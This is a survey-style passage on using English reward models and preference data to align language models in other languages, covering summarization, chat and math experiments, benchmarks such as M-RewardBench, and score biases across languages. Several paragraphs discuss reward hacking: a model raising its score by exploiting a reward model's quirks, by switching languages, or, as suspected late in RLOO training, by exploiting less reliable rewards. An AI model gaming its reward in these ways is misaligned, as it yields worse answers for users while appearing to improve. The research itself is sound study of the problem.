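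The adapters and the learning rate are less likely causes, because Chirkova and Nikoulina's LoRA model used the right language as often as their fully tuned one, even at ten times the learning rate that Kew and colleagues used. Random sampling may also have contributed, because it sometimes picks an English opening even when a German one is more probable.

The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of few examples, much repetition and random sampling, and the scoring rule probably makes the problem look worse. This is an inference from two experiments that differ in many ways.

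Researchers could first regrade Kew and colleagues' saved answers without the wrong-language ones, which would require no new training. To settle the question, they could tune the same Llama 2 model on 3,200 and on 15,000 English examples from one source, with adapters and with full fine-tuning, at several learning rates and for equal numbers of steps. They would repeat each run with 200 of the examples translated into Spanish, and test all the models on the same prompts with both ways of choosing tokens. If the best English-only run, selected on separate prompts, matched the best run with Spanish in languages other than Spanish, a second language would not be necessary. If it fell short, Kew and colleagues would be right that it is, and separate scores for language and helpfulness would show whether the English-only model was failing to answer in the prompt's language or answering less helpfully.

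## Using an English reward model to align another language

Outside English, preference data is harder to get than instruction data. Developers can translate instructions or have a model generate them, but preferences should in principle come from people, who may need to judge new answers each time the model changes. Wu and colleagues avoided this work by reusing a reward model from another language unchanged. An English reward model improved summaries in five other languages, and LLM judges often rated these summaries higher than those produced using a reward model for the target language. For chat in Spanish, however, human raters did not confirm the improvement.

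### The procedure

With English as the source language and Spanish as the target, the steps are:

1. Tune a multilingual base model on Spanish documents and summaries. This is the starting model.
2. Tune a second copy of the base model on English summaries, then train it on English judgments. This is the reward model.
3. Give the starting model a Spanish document and let it write summaries in Spanish.
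4. Score each Spanish summary with the English reward model.
5. Either return the summary with the highest score (best-of-n) or use the scores to adjust the starting model (reinforcement learning).

For summaries, the human judgments were ratings of single texts as good or bad. If z is 1 for a good summary and 0 for a bad one, the reward model's loss is

−[ z log σ(r(x, y)) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r(x, y))) ],

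so σ(r(x, y)) estimates the probability that a rater would call summary y of document x good. For chat, the judgments were comparisons, and the reward model used the pairwise loss. In best-of-n, the researchers sampled 64 responses per prompt. In reinforcement learning, they set the drift penalty β to 0.1.

### Two assumptions

The method assumes that translation preserves quality, so a good English summary would still be good in Spanish. This is plausible for summaries, because leaving out the main point is a fault in any language, but less so where good answers depend on local culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models scored culture-related content inconsistently across languages, and that some models built on Llama and Gemma were biased toward English.

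The method also assumes that the reward model can process the target language, an ability it must have gained in pretraining because its later training is all in English. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well an English-trained reward works when different parts of its input are in English. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with DPO on English preferences, and scored each response by how much more likely that training had made it. They checked how often the scores matched GPT-4o's preferences between responses in Spanish, Russian, German and French.

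When the prompt was in English and the answer in the target language, they agreed 65% of the time. With the prompt in the target language too, as in Wu and colleagues' procedure, agreement fell to 56%. When the answers were translated into English, agreement was 47%, slightly worse than chance. The comparison favors the first option because the answer pairs were selected using that option. But training on each score gave the same ranking, and training on the scores of translated answers made the model worse in every language except English.

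A reward model may also score the same content higher in one language than in another. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same content in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81), and English had the lowest average. This doesn't affect best-of-n if all the candidates are in one language, because only their order matters. In reinforcement learning, however, a model could raise its score by switching languages. Zhou and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test it in training. In the summarization and chat experiments, the reward model didn't see the instruction naming the language, so it could not directly check whether the response followed it.

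### Summaries and chat

Wu and colleagues tested summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, using mT5-XL, a 3.7-billion-parameter version of mT5. They used each language as the source for every other, which gave 30 cross-lingual pairs. They tested chat in English, Spanish and Russian with PaLM-2-XXS, a small member of the PaLM 2 family. Reinforcement learning barely helped on the chat data, as the dataset's creators had also found, so the chat results are for best-of-n.

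Scores from the target language's own reward model rose in nearly every experiment. LLM judges (GPT-4 and the larger PaLM-2-L) and people also compared each aligned model with its starting point. According to PaLM-2-L, best-of-n with a foreign reward model won an average of 58.8% of the summary comparisons. Four of the 30 language pairs fell below 50%, all with a Russian or Vietnamese reward model and German or English summaries. The English reward model did better than that average overall, with win rates from 56.4% in German to 70.7% in Russian.

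Human raters judged only English and Spanish outputs, so Spanish is the only other language in which people tested an English reward model. The table shows the Spanish models' win rates in percent.

| Task and method | Reward model | People | PaLM-2-L | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | English | 67.4 | 66.1 | 62.7 |
| Summaries, best-of-n | Spanish | 69.0 | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | English | 65.9 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
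| Summaries, reinforcement learning | Spanish | 62.7 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Chat, best-of-n | English | 52.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| Chat, best-of-n | Spanish | 56.4 | 62.4 | 56.6 |

People clearly preferred Spanish summaries that were chosen by the English reward model or written by a model trained with it. In chat, they preferred the aligned model only 52% of the time. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this result is compatible with either no improvement or a moderate one. The gain was much larger when PaLM-2-L was the judge, but it agreed with people on only 62% of the Spanish chat comparisons.

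The study's best-known figure, that people preferred aligned models in more than 70% of cases, comes from the reverse case, in which a Spanish reward model improved an English chat model. The English model won 71.4% of comparisons. This shows that a reward model can work in a language other than the one it was trained on, but it is little evidence of how much English preference data helps Spanish speakers.

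An alternative to direct transfer is translate-train, which means machine-translating the English judgments into Spanish, for example, and training a Spanish reward model on them. Over the 30 language pairs, translate-train had an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for direct transfer. About three quarters of the difference came from the five pairs with English as the source, where direct transfer averaged 64.7% and translate-train 58.7%. Direct transfer also takes less work, because the same English reward model can be used for every target language.

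### Newer models

Summarizing articles is a narrow task, and both base models are now old. Gupta and Srikumar (*Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, 2025) applied best-of-n to six chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse families, using reward models trained only on English preferences. They tested the models on open-ended prompts in nine languages, including Hindi, Punjabi and Telugu, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

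With 100 samples and a reward model of only 2 billion parameters, every chat model won at least 20 percentage points more comparisons than it lost, and the two Llama models won over 35 points more. If ties count as half a win, these margins equal win rates of about 60% and 68%. Most of the gain came from the first 25 samples. A larger reward model barely helped the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, so what works for one chat model may not work for another. The averages include English, which may have raised them.

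English reward models also helped on programming and math prompts. Choosing answers by their probability under a language model instead, a rough measure of fluency, did not consistently improve results on those prompts and sometimes made them worse. This suggests that the reward models were probably measuring more than fluency.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, also used an English reward model's scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of the model's four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, then trained it on these pairs with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. Reward models for Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese did no better than the English one, but they were trained on machine translations of the English judgments, so translation errors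 may have made them less accurate.

### When a foreign reward model beats the native one

Wu and colleagues' native reward models did not have this handicap, because they learned from judgments of texts in their own languages. Even so, with PaLM-2-L as the judge, the foreign reward model beat the native one in 17 of the 30 summarization pairs under best-of-n. This is surprising, because one would expect judgments of Turkish summaries, for example, to be the best guide to writing them.

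The researchers suggest that native reward models are easier to exploit, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls reward hacking. Suppose summaries containing a certain Turkish word happened to get good ratings. A Turkish reward model may learn to reward the word itself, and a Turkish summarizer can then raise its score by using the word more often. An English reward model has similar quirks, but they concern English words, which a Turkish summarizer rarely writes. Its scores might therefore depend more on features that the languages share, such as whether the summary covers the main point.

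Wu and colleagues tested this by predicting each reward model's scores from word counts alone. On average, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.65) when the reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Word counts also reflect the length of a text, so a good fit doesn't prove that a reward model relies on misleading words. Word counts in the target language also explain most of the variation in scores from reward models trained on another language.

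Their other evidence is also weak. When the native reward model was the judge, foreign reward models beat it less often, which the researchers take as a sign that it overrates responses with quirks it has learned to reward. But in best-of-n, the native reward model selects the response it scores highest, so it would score that response above the alternatives even if it had learned no quirks. Translate-train's lower win rates also fit the explanation, since a reward model trained on translated data can learn quirks tied to target-language words, but translation errors could also lower the win rates.

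The individual win rates provide another test of whether the mismatch between languages protects against exploitation. If it does, most foreign reward models should benefit, including those used on English summaries. The table shows average win rates (%) for summaries selected by best-of-n.

| Language of the summaries | Language of the reward model | PaLM-2-L | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five besides English | English | 64.7 | 62.9 |
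| The five besides English | The same language | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| The five besides English | Another of the five | 59.6 | 58.6 |
| English | English | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| English | One of the other five | 49.9 | 53.1 |

The English reward model beat the native one in all five other languages according to both judges, while the other foreign reward models did about as well as native ones. In English, the foreign reward models did worse than the native one. A simpler explanation is that the English reward model was better, perhaps because it was trained on 14,031 judgments, compared with 7,679 to 8,741 for each of the others. The researchers suggest that English may have had more or better raters. Protection from quirks could still explain why the other foreign reward models did no worse than native ones.

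Reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to exploit a reward model's quirks, so the advantage of a foreign reward model should be larger there. With GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage disappeared, with the English reward model averaging a 58.4% win rate in the other five languages and the native ones 58.5%. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model still led by up to 3 points in Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The researchers also found no clear relation between a model's win rate and how far it had drifted from its starting point, so they saw no sign that the models were exploiting their rewards. This weakens their explanation for the foreign advantage, since it leaves little overfitting for a foreign reward model to reduce.

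Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, came closer to a fair comparison by giving each language the same amount of data. Their reward models rate each step of a math solution, and the solution's score is the average of those ratings. They translated the English training data into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese, then used best-of-n, picking the highest-scoring of 64 solutions to each problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent over those six languages.

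| Model writing the solutions | Same-language reward model | English reward model | Reward model for all seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 41.4 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned for math | 42.4 | 42.7 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 |

With equal data, English and same-language reward models differed by less than a point, even though the same-language ones were trained on machine translations. Using any of them was far better than using no reward model. Across the seven training languages, the Llama model solved 24% of the problems with a single attempt and about 44% when the English reward model selected from its attempts. Math answers are right or wrong, so quirks of wording may matter less than in summaries. Still, the small gap between English and same-language reward models fits the view that the English reward model's lead in summarization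 came from its training data.

### Instruction data in the target language

The summarizers in these experiments had all learned from original summaries in the target language. To find out how much this mattered, Wu and colleagues replaced those summaries with machine translations of the English ones and again applied the English reward model.

With best-of-n, the win rate dropped sharply. In Turkish, it fell from 67.2% to 47.1% against the summarizer tuned on original Turkish data with no reward model. Translated instruction data plus an English reward model was therefore slightly worse than original Turkish instruction data alone.

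Apart from translation errors, the English and Turkish data also differed in their mix of texts, such as news stories and how-to articles. To isolate the effect of translation, the researchers translated the Turkish data into English and back, which added errors but kept the same articles. The win rate was then 61.7%, so most of the loss came from the difference in content.

They also repeated the experiment with only how-to articles for both the instruction data and the judgments. In the five languages besides English, the English reward model averaged a win rate of 57.9% with original instruction data and 52.2% with translations, although translations did better in Russian and Vietnamese. This experiment also produced the clearest failure of reward transfer, which was from the other languages to English. With original English instruction data, all five non-English reward models made the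 English summaries worse, with win rates between 29% and 39%.

Reinforcement learning handled translated instruction data better than best-of-n did, probably because it changes the model itself. In Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, the average win rate was 56.3% with translated data and 55.6% with original data. In German, the win rate collapsed to 28.8%. Three of the five runs that transferred into English also collapsed. The researchers blame the collapses on not tuning each language pair separately, which would have been very expensive.

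They recommend instruction data originally written in the target language wherever it exists. If a developer has only translations, the translated texts should resemble what users will ask for, and reinforcement learning is the better choice if the developer can check that each run has worked.

### Choosing the source language

With best-of-n, English was the best source for all six summarization languages according to PaLM-2-L, and for all three chat languages. A source that worked well for one target usually worked well for others, so a developer could choose one by testing it on a few languages. The ranking changed with reinforcement learning. In GPT-4's evaluations, the Vietnamese reward model ranked first for each of the other five languages, although Vietnamese had been among the worst sources for best-of-n. A ranking from one method may be misleading for the other.

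The researchers could not predict which language pairs would work. The reward models' accuracy in their own languages did not explain the results, since the Turkish model was the most accurate and the English model was among the least. The Vietnamese model was 71.3% accurate on Vietnamese summaries, compared with 67.9% for always guessing the more common label. Even for a single target language, a reward model's accuracy in that language barely correlated with the quality of the models it was used to align (rank correlation 0.1). The amounts of pretraining text, instruction data and judgments did not match the ranking either.

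Similarity between the languages was no better at predicting how well a reward model would transfer. The researchers tested 123 grammatical and phonetic features, comparing win rates between languages that shared a feature and languages that did not. Four differences were significant at the 5% level, but about six would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. With only six languages, however, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The Russian reward model transferred poorly, perhaps because Russian was the only one of the six not written in the Latin alphabet. But in Wang and colleagues' math experiments, a Russian reward model was the best for French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai.

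For summarization, a reward model trained on both English and German judgments did about as well in all six languages as one trained on English alone. English is therefore a sensible default, especially since English preference data is the easiest to find. But all six languages have a lot of text on the web, so the results may not hold for languages with much less. In low-resource Indian languages, reward model scores can still differ a lot from those in English, so *Relic* (2025) proposes giving the reward model worked examples in its prompt.

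## How accurately English reward models judge other languages

A higher win rate shows that an English reward model is useful in another language, but it doesn't measure how often the model's judgments are right. Researchers can measure that with pairs of responses whose ranking they already know. On these tests, small reward models trained on English preferences have been at least as accurate as models trained on machine translations into the target language. The English-trained models are still less accurate in other languages than in English, and in languages with very little text online, the accuracy of reward models can be close to chance.

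### The test

The usual English test is RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The reward model scores both, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher, which would be 50% with random guessing.

The pairs fall into four categories. Chat covers ordinary requests, and hard chat covers pairs in which the better response is harder to spot. In the safety category, the better response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. In the reasoning category, it correctly solves a programming or math problem.

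To test reward models in other languages, researchers translate the prompt and both responses and assume that the better response is still better. This assumption fails for some prompts, such as one that asks for two rhymes for "moon", because the correct answer, "soon" and "loon", makes no sense in translation. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated the test into 23 languages with Google Translate and removed such prompts, which left 2,869 pairs.

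They also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated responses. At first, the speakers agreed with the English labels 80% to 87% of the time. Most disagreements were in the safety category, where some people preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. After the researchers filtered the pairs and discussed these cases with the speakers, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. The later figures are therefore not an independent check, but they suggest that most labels still applied after translation.

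### English and translated preference data

Hong and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in the language of their preference data. They combined five English datasets into about 86,000 training pairs and translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese with X-ALMA. They trained a separate reward model on each language version, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and later from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They tested the models on their own translations of RewardBench. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the benchmark's four categories.

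| Test language | Llama 3B, trained on the test language | Llama 3B, trained on English | Qwen 3B, trained on the test language | Qwen 3B, trained on English | Qwen 7B, trained on the test language | Qwen 7B, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 90.0 | – | 86.8 | – | 89.9 |
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
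| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

Among the 3-billion-parameter models, those trained on English scored higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. The next table breaks down this advantage by category, with Llama's figure first and Qwen's second.

| Test language | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
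|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 / +2.0 | +2.0 / −0.2 | +1.3 / +3.5 | +6.9 / +5.4 |
| Italian | +7.6 / +6.1 | +6.8 / +0.4 | +0.2 / +2.7 | +9.4 / +3.2 |
| Korean | +0.2 / +2.3 | +0.6 / −1.6 | +3.4 / +4.5 | +12.9 / +12.2 |
| Chinese | −14.0 / −11.1 | +4.1 / +3.1 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +26.7 / +16.9 |

Much of the advantage comes from reasoning. Without that category, it shrinks to an average of 1.7 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen.

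In Chinese chat, reward models trained on English did much worse. The English-trained Llama model got 54.7% of those pairs right, barely better than guessing, while the models trained on the other four languages got 61% to 69%. Both Qwen sizes showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be chance. Someone building a Chinese chatbot would choose the wrong reward model if they looked only at the overall averages.

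### Whether English is a lingua franca

Hong and colleagues found that, for small models, English preference data worked better than machine translations of it. They conclude that English is a "lingua franca" for reward models, meaning that English preference data is a good basis for judging other languages too, but this claim is broader than their experiment supports.

The translated data was at a disadvantage. ArmoRM, an existing English reward model, labeled 60,000 of the 108,000 pairs from which the researchers drew their training set. It judged the English texts, so its labels may not fit the translations as well. The English-trained Llama model came within a point of ArmoRM's accuracy in all five languages, so it may largely have learned to imitate ArmoRM. A reward model trained on Korean speakers' preferences about Korean responses would allow a fairer comparison. Wu and colleagues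 used judgments originally made in each language, but they had far fewer of them than in English.

The results also suggest that the translated training data was misleading in the languages it was translated into. Of the five Llama models, the one trained on Chinese was the worst at judging Chinese, behind even the one trained on Korean. Of the five smaller Qwen models, the one trained on Korean was the worst at judging Korean. The Chinese-trained Llama model ordered 86.6% of the reasoning pairs correctly in English but only 52.6% in Chinese, so it had evidently learned to judge code and math but could not do so in the language it was trained on.

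Poor translation of the test may be part of the reason. A translation system can easily break a program by changing a keyword or a variable name. On Hong and colleagues' test, the English-trained Llama model's reasoning accuracy fell from 95.5% in English to between 72% and 79% in the other languages. On Gureja and colleagues' translation, accuracy fell less on reasoning than on any other category. The ten best reward models lost about 2 points on average, and none lost more than 7.

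In Chinese, GPT-4o scored 72.1% on Hong and colleagues' test and 79.8% on Gureja and colleagues'. In Korean, it scored 75.2% and 79.2%. The tests differ in more than their translations, for example in which prompts they include, but the gaps suggest that Hong and colleagues' translations were worse. If so, the largest advantage of English training appeared in the least reliable part of their test.

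With the larger Qwen model, the advantage nearly vanished, averaging 0.4 points over the four languages. The Spanish-trained version was the best of the five in Spanish, Italian and Chinese, and averaged 77.0% across the four languages, compared with 76.0% for the English-trained version. That one-point difference could be chance on a test of this size, but there is no sign here that training on English has a special advantage.

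Both families of starting models had already been trained on the target languages. About 8% of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's pretraining were in languages other than English, and Qwen2.5's pretraining covered more than 30 languages. The researchers also started from chat models, which had been through multilingual post-training. The experiment therefore shows what a reward model can do without Korean preference data only when its starting model has already been trained on Korean.

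### Changes to the model's representations

Hong and colleagues suggest that English training works best because it disturbs the starting model least. To measure this, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded its hidden state for each one, a list of numbers that represents the passage inside the model. They stacked the five lists into a matrix, calculated its singular values σ₁ to σ₅ (from largest to smallest), and took the share of the largest:

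f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅).

If the five hidden states all point in the same direction, only σ₁ is above zero and f is 1. If they have equal length and are at right angles to one another, σ₁ through σ₅ are equal and f is 0.2. A rise in f during training means the representations of the five languages have become more alike.

English training kept f closest to its value in the starting model, and Korean training raised it most. The changes were larger in Llama, which also lost more accuracy when trained on the target language. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is a correlation across two models and five training languages. A high f is not necessarily bad, since many explanations of cross-lingual transfer depend on a model representing the same content similarly in different languages.

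The researchers also argue that Llama's and Qwen's representations are worth preserving because they come from multilingual pretraining. They compared the models' token representations with those of OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained mostly on English, and found that these two represented English tokens differently from tokens in other languages. They did not train reward models on OLMo-1B or SmolLM-1.7B, which would have better tested how much depends on the starting model.

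### From accuracy to better answers

When Hong and colleagues used the English reward model to train a chat model with DPO, its win rate rose most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. Their introduction reports an average rise of 9.5% across the four languages. An average can't be higher than the largest value, so the 9.5% is either a mistake or a relative increase rather than a gain in percentage points.

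In Chinese, the assistant trained with the English reward model did about as well as the one trained with the Chinese reward model, even though the English-trained reward models judged Chinese chat poorly. Each DPO pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers, so the difference in quality may often have been large enough for a weak reward model to rank them correctly. GPT-4o, which judged the results, was also less reliable in Chinese than in the other languages on the researchers' own test.

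### Accuracy in 23 languages

Gureja and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy existing reward models lose outside English. They tested about two dozen models of three kinds. Classifiers, like Hong and colleagues' models, output a score. Implicit reward models are chat models trained with DPO. They score a response based on how much more likely that training made it. Generative reward models are LLM judges that compare two responses and write a verdict.

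The generative models lost an average of 3 points of accuracy outside English, and the other two kinds lost more than 8. The largest losses were 6 points for a generative model and more than 13 for each of the other kinds. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models in percent.

| Model | Kind | Average over 23 languages | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 83.5 | French, 85.2 | Persian, 81.9 |
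| Llama 3.1 70B | Generative | 75.5 | French, 77.6 | Korean, 73.2 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 76.2 | Spanish, 79.8 | Hebrew, 64.0 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | 70.5 | Portuguese, 75.5 | Greek, 60.5 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | Classifier | 66.9 | Portuguese, 75.2 | Hindi, 56.3 |
| Tülu 2 13B | Implicit | 68.1 | German, 73.6 | Persian, 57.5 |

Chat accounts for much of the difference between generative and non-generative reward models. Among the ten best models, the three non-generative ones lost an average of 17 points on chat, while the seven generative ones lost less than 2. Hong and colleagues' poor results on Chinese chat may therefore be an extreme case of a common weakness. But the generative models include much larger ones, so the gap does not show that writing a verdict works better than producing a score.

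Some of the lost accuracy comes from the translations. When the researchers replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker system, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. They didn't test human translations, so it's unknown how much of the gap would remain with perfect ones.

A translated test also fails to detect a reward model's preference for translationese, because both responses in each pair are translations. In actual use, a model with that preference might choose a stilted answer over a natural one. In their study of translationese, Zhang and colleagues found that the machine-translated texts a judge preferred tended to be easy to predict from their English versions.

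Gureja and colleagues' findings are compatible with the advantage of English data. When trained on English, Hong and colleagues' Llama reward model was right 71.6% of the time in Korean and 90.0% of the time in English. When trained on Korean translations, it was right 67.3% of the time in Korean. English data was thus better for judging Korean by 4.3 points, even though the English-trained model was 18.4 points less accurate in Korean than in English. The effect of changing the training data doesn't predict the effect of changing the test language, or vice versa.

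### Languages with very little data

The 23 languages in M-RewardBench all have a fair amount of text online. *Relic* (2025) tests two open reward models built on Llama in four Indian languages that have less: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. The test data comes from three English preference datasets, translated into these languages and then corrected by hand.

Across the 24 combinations of language, dataset and model, accuracy ranged from 44% to 63% and averaged about 53%. In one example, where a user asked how to hotwire a car, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the safe response higher in English and Hindi. In Bodo, it scored the unsafe response higher (−2.45, compared with −3.64 for the safe one), so best-of-n with this model would have returned the unsafe answer.

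*Relic* adds worked examples to the reward model's prompt. They come from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali, and each pairs a good response with a bad one. A separate retriever model learns which examples best help the reward model tell good responses from bad ones. The examples it chose raised average accuracy to about 65% without changing the reward model. Choosing examples only for their relevance helped much less, and random examples mostly didn't help.

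At 65% accuracy, the reward model still misjudges about one pair in three. The retriever also needs some labeled responses in the target language for training, though these can be single responses marked good or bad, which are easier to collect than comparisons. The results show that a reward model can make better use of what it has already learned, but not whether the higher accuracy leads to better assistants.

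### Training reward models on many languages

Adding other languages to the training data helps, but less than one might expect. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, starting from three sizes of Qwen3. They used reasoning written by a larger model to teach these models to reason about responses before scoring them. They compared the trained models with the untuned Qwen3 models and with R3, an earlier series trained only on English.

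The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench (in English), M-RewardBench, and MM-Eval, a test in 18 languages whose questions are not parallel translations of a single set.

| Qwen3 size | Reward training | RewardBench | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 88.0 | 84.5 | 80.1 |
| 4B | English (R3) | 87.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| 4B | 72 languages (mR3) | 89.7 | 87.6 | 82.6 |
| 8B | None | 88.8 | 86.6 | 82.0 |
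| 8B | English (R3) | 88.8 | 85.9 | 80.0 |
| 8B | 72 languages (mR3) | 90.5 | 88.4 | 84.8 |
| 14B | None | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| 14B | English (R3) | 91.0 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| 14B | 72 languages (mR3) | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 |

The multilingual mR3 models beat the English-only R3 models in other languages at every size. But R3 was trained on only 4,000 or 14,000 examples, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference, especially at the two smaller sizes, where mR3 was also better in English. At 14 billion parameters, the two were about equal in English, and mR3 led by 1.1 points on M-RewardBench and 2.0 on MM-Eval. This is better evidence that multilingual training helped, though the effect is small.

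The models were already good judges before tuning. The untuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was only 1.3 points less accurate on M-RewardBench than in English. Training on English widened the gap to 2.9 points because only the English score improved, while training on 72 languages instead gave a gap of 1.6 points. For this model, the main benefit of multilingual data was therefore that accuracy improved in other languages as well as in English.

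Even after this training, the models judged best when both the instructions and their own reasoning were in English. But their accuracy improved most when they reasoned in the language of the responses, and it surpassed that of the untuned models reasoning in English. A native speaker can therefore check why a model preferred one answer by reading its explanation in their own language, with a modest loss of accuracy.

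A more accurate reward model did not always produce a better chat model. Anugraha and colleagues used each of two reward models to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 with DPO. The larger mR3 model beat Nemotron-Multilingual-49B by 10 points on MM-Eval and was about equal on M-RewardBench. Yet training with Nemotron raised the chat model's win rate across 23 languages from 39.1% to 47.0%, while training with mR3 raised it to 45.2%. The mR3-trained model did better on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

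### Newer models and the limits of ranking

By 2026, a reward model trained only on English preferences could come close to its English accuracy in several other languages. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was built on a multilingual model but trained on English preference data. It scored 88.2% across the 23 languages of M-RewardBench, 12 points more than the best classifier in Gureja and colleagues' study. Its accuracy was between 90% and 91% in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies an average of about 87% in the other 17 languages. The general-purpose model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 90.8% across all 23.

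English preference data looks more useful in these results than it did in the 2024 studies. The results don't show whether the improvement came from better English data or a better starting model, and none of the 23 languages has as little training text as Bodo.

High accuracy can also hide that reward models tend to score lower-resource languages higher, because the order of two Ukrainian responses stays the same if both scores rise by the same amount. But if a developer blocks every response that scores below a fixed threshold, more bad Ukrainian responses than bad English ones will get through.

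Zhou and colleagues measured this effect with a threshold that half of all responses would pass. On the safety pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was 93% accurate in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English responses passed the threshold, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse response, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the threshold blocked only the English version. The responses were translations with the same content, though some of the shift may come from how the translations read.

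Two newer LLM judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same bias, with acceptance rates that differed between languages by 14 to 33 points. The reward model tended to give higher scores to text that was harder for it to predict, but this did not fully explain the differences between languages.

A separate threshold for each language would correct the average shift, but only if the filter identified the language correctly. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, and a standard language identifier labeled 44% of these prompts as English. The filter then applied the lower English threshold to them, and the share of responses it accepted rose from 50% to 75%.

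## Preference and reinforcement training on English data

Wu and colleagues used an English reward model to improve a Spanish summarizer, which still wrote in Spanish during training. A developer can also train an assistant only on English prompts and responses, so any improvement in its Spanish has to carry over from English. English-only preference training slightly improved chat in 22 other languages, and English-only reinforcement learning on puzzles raised scores in other languages about four fifths as much as in English. But the size of the effect depends on the method and the model, and some models became much worse at tasks outside their training data.

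### English-only preference data

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had instruction-tuned in 23 languages but not yet trained on preferences. Any gap in language coverage would therefore come only from the preference stage. The researchers machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the 22 other languages. For each prompt, they collected responses from two other Cohere models, and a reward model picked the better one.

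They trained Aya on this data in two ways. DPO learns from the fixed pairs. The other method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), is a form of online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them. Here it wrote two responses to each prompt. Apart from the drift penalty, the training signal for the first response is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

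and the signal for the second is the same number with the opposite sign. The better response becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, by an amount that grows with the difference in score.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya on 200 instructions per language. Ties were possible, so the table shows the win percentage minus the loss percentage. The five-language data had the same total size, divided equally among English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese.

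| Preference data | Method | English | Languages not in the preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 18.5 | 2.0 |
| English | RLOO | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Five languages | DPO | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Five languages | RLOO | 25.0 | 19.4 |

If ties count as half a win, a margin of 7.3 points equals a win rate of about 54%, and 19.4 points equals about 60%. With English-only data, RLOO helped the other languages almost as much as English, while DPO mostly helped English. Each English figure is based on 200 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 13 points. DPO's average gain of 2.0 points could also be due to chance.

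Adding four languages had a clearer effect. It more than doubled RLOO's gain in languages outside the training data, much as a few extra languages had helped in instruction tuning. Spreading the same 50,000 prompts over all 23 languages further improved summaries but not chat. With 230,000 prompts, RLOO's results got worse after half a pass through the data. The researchers suspect that the model had begun to exploit the reward model in languages where the reward scores were less reliable.

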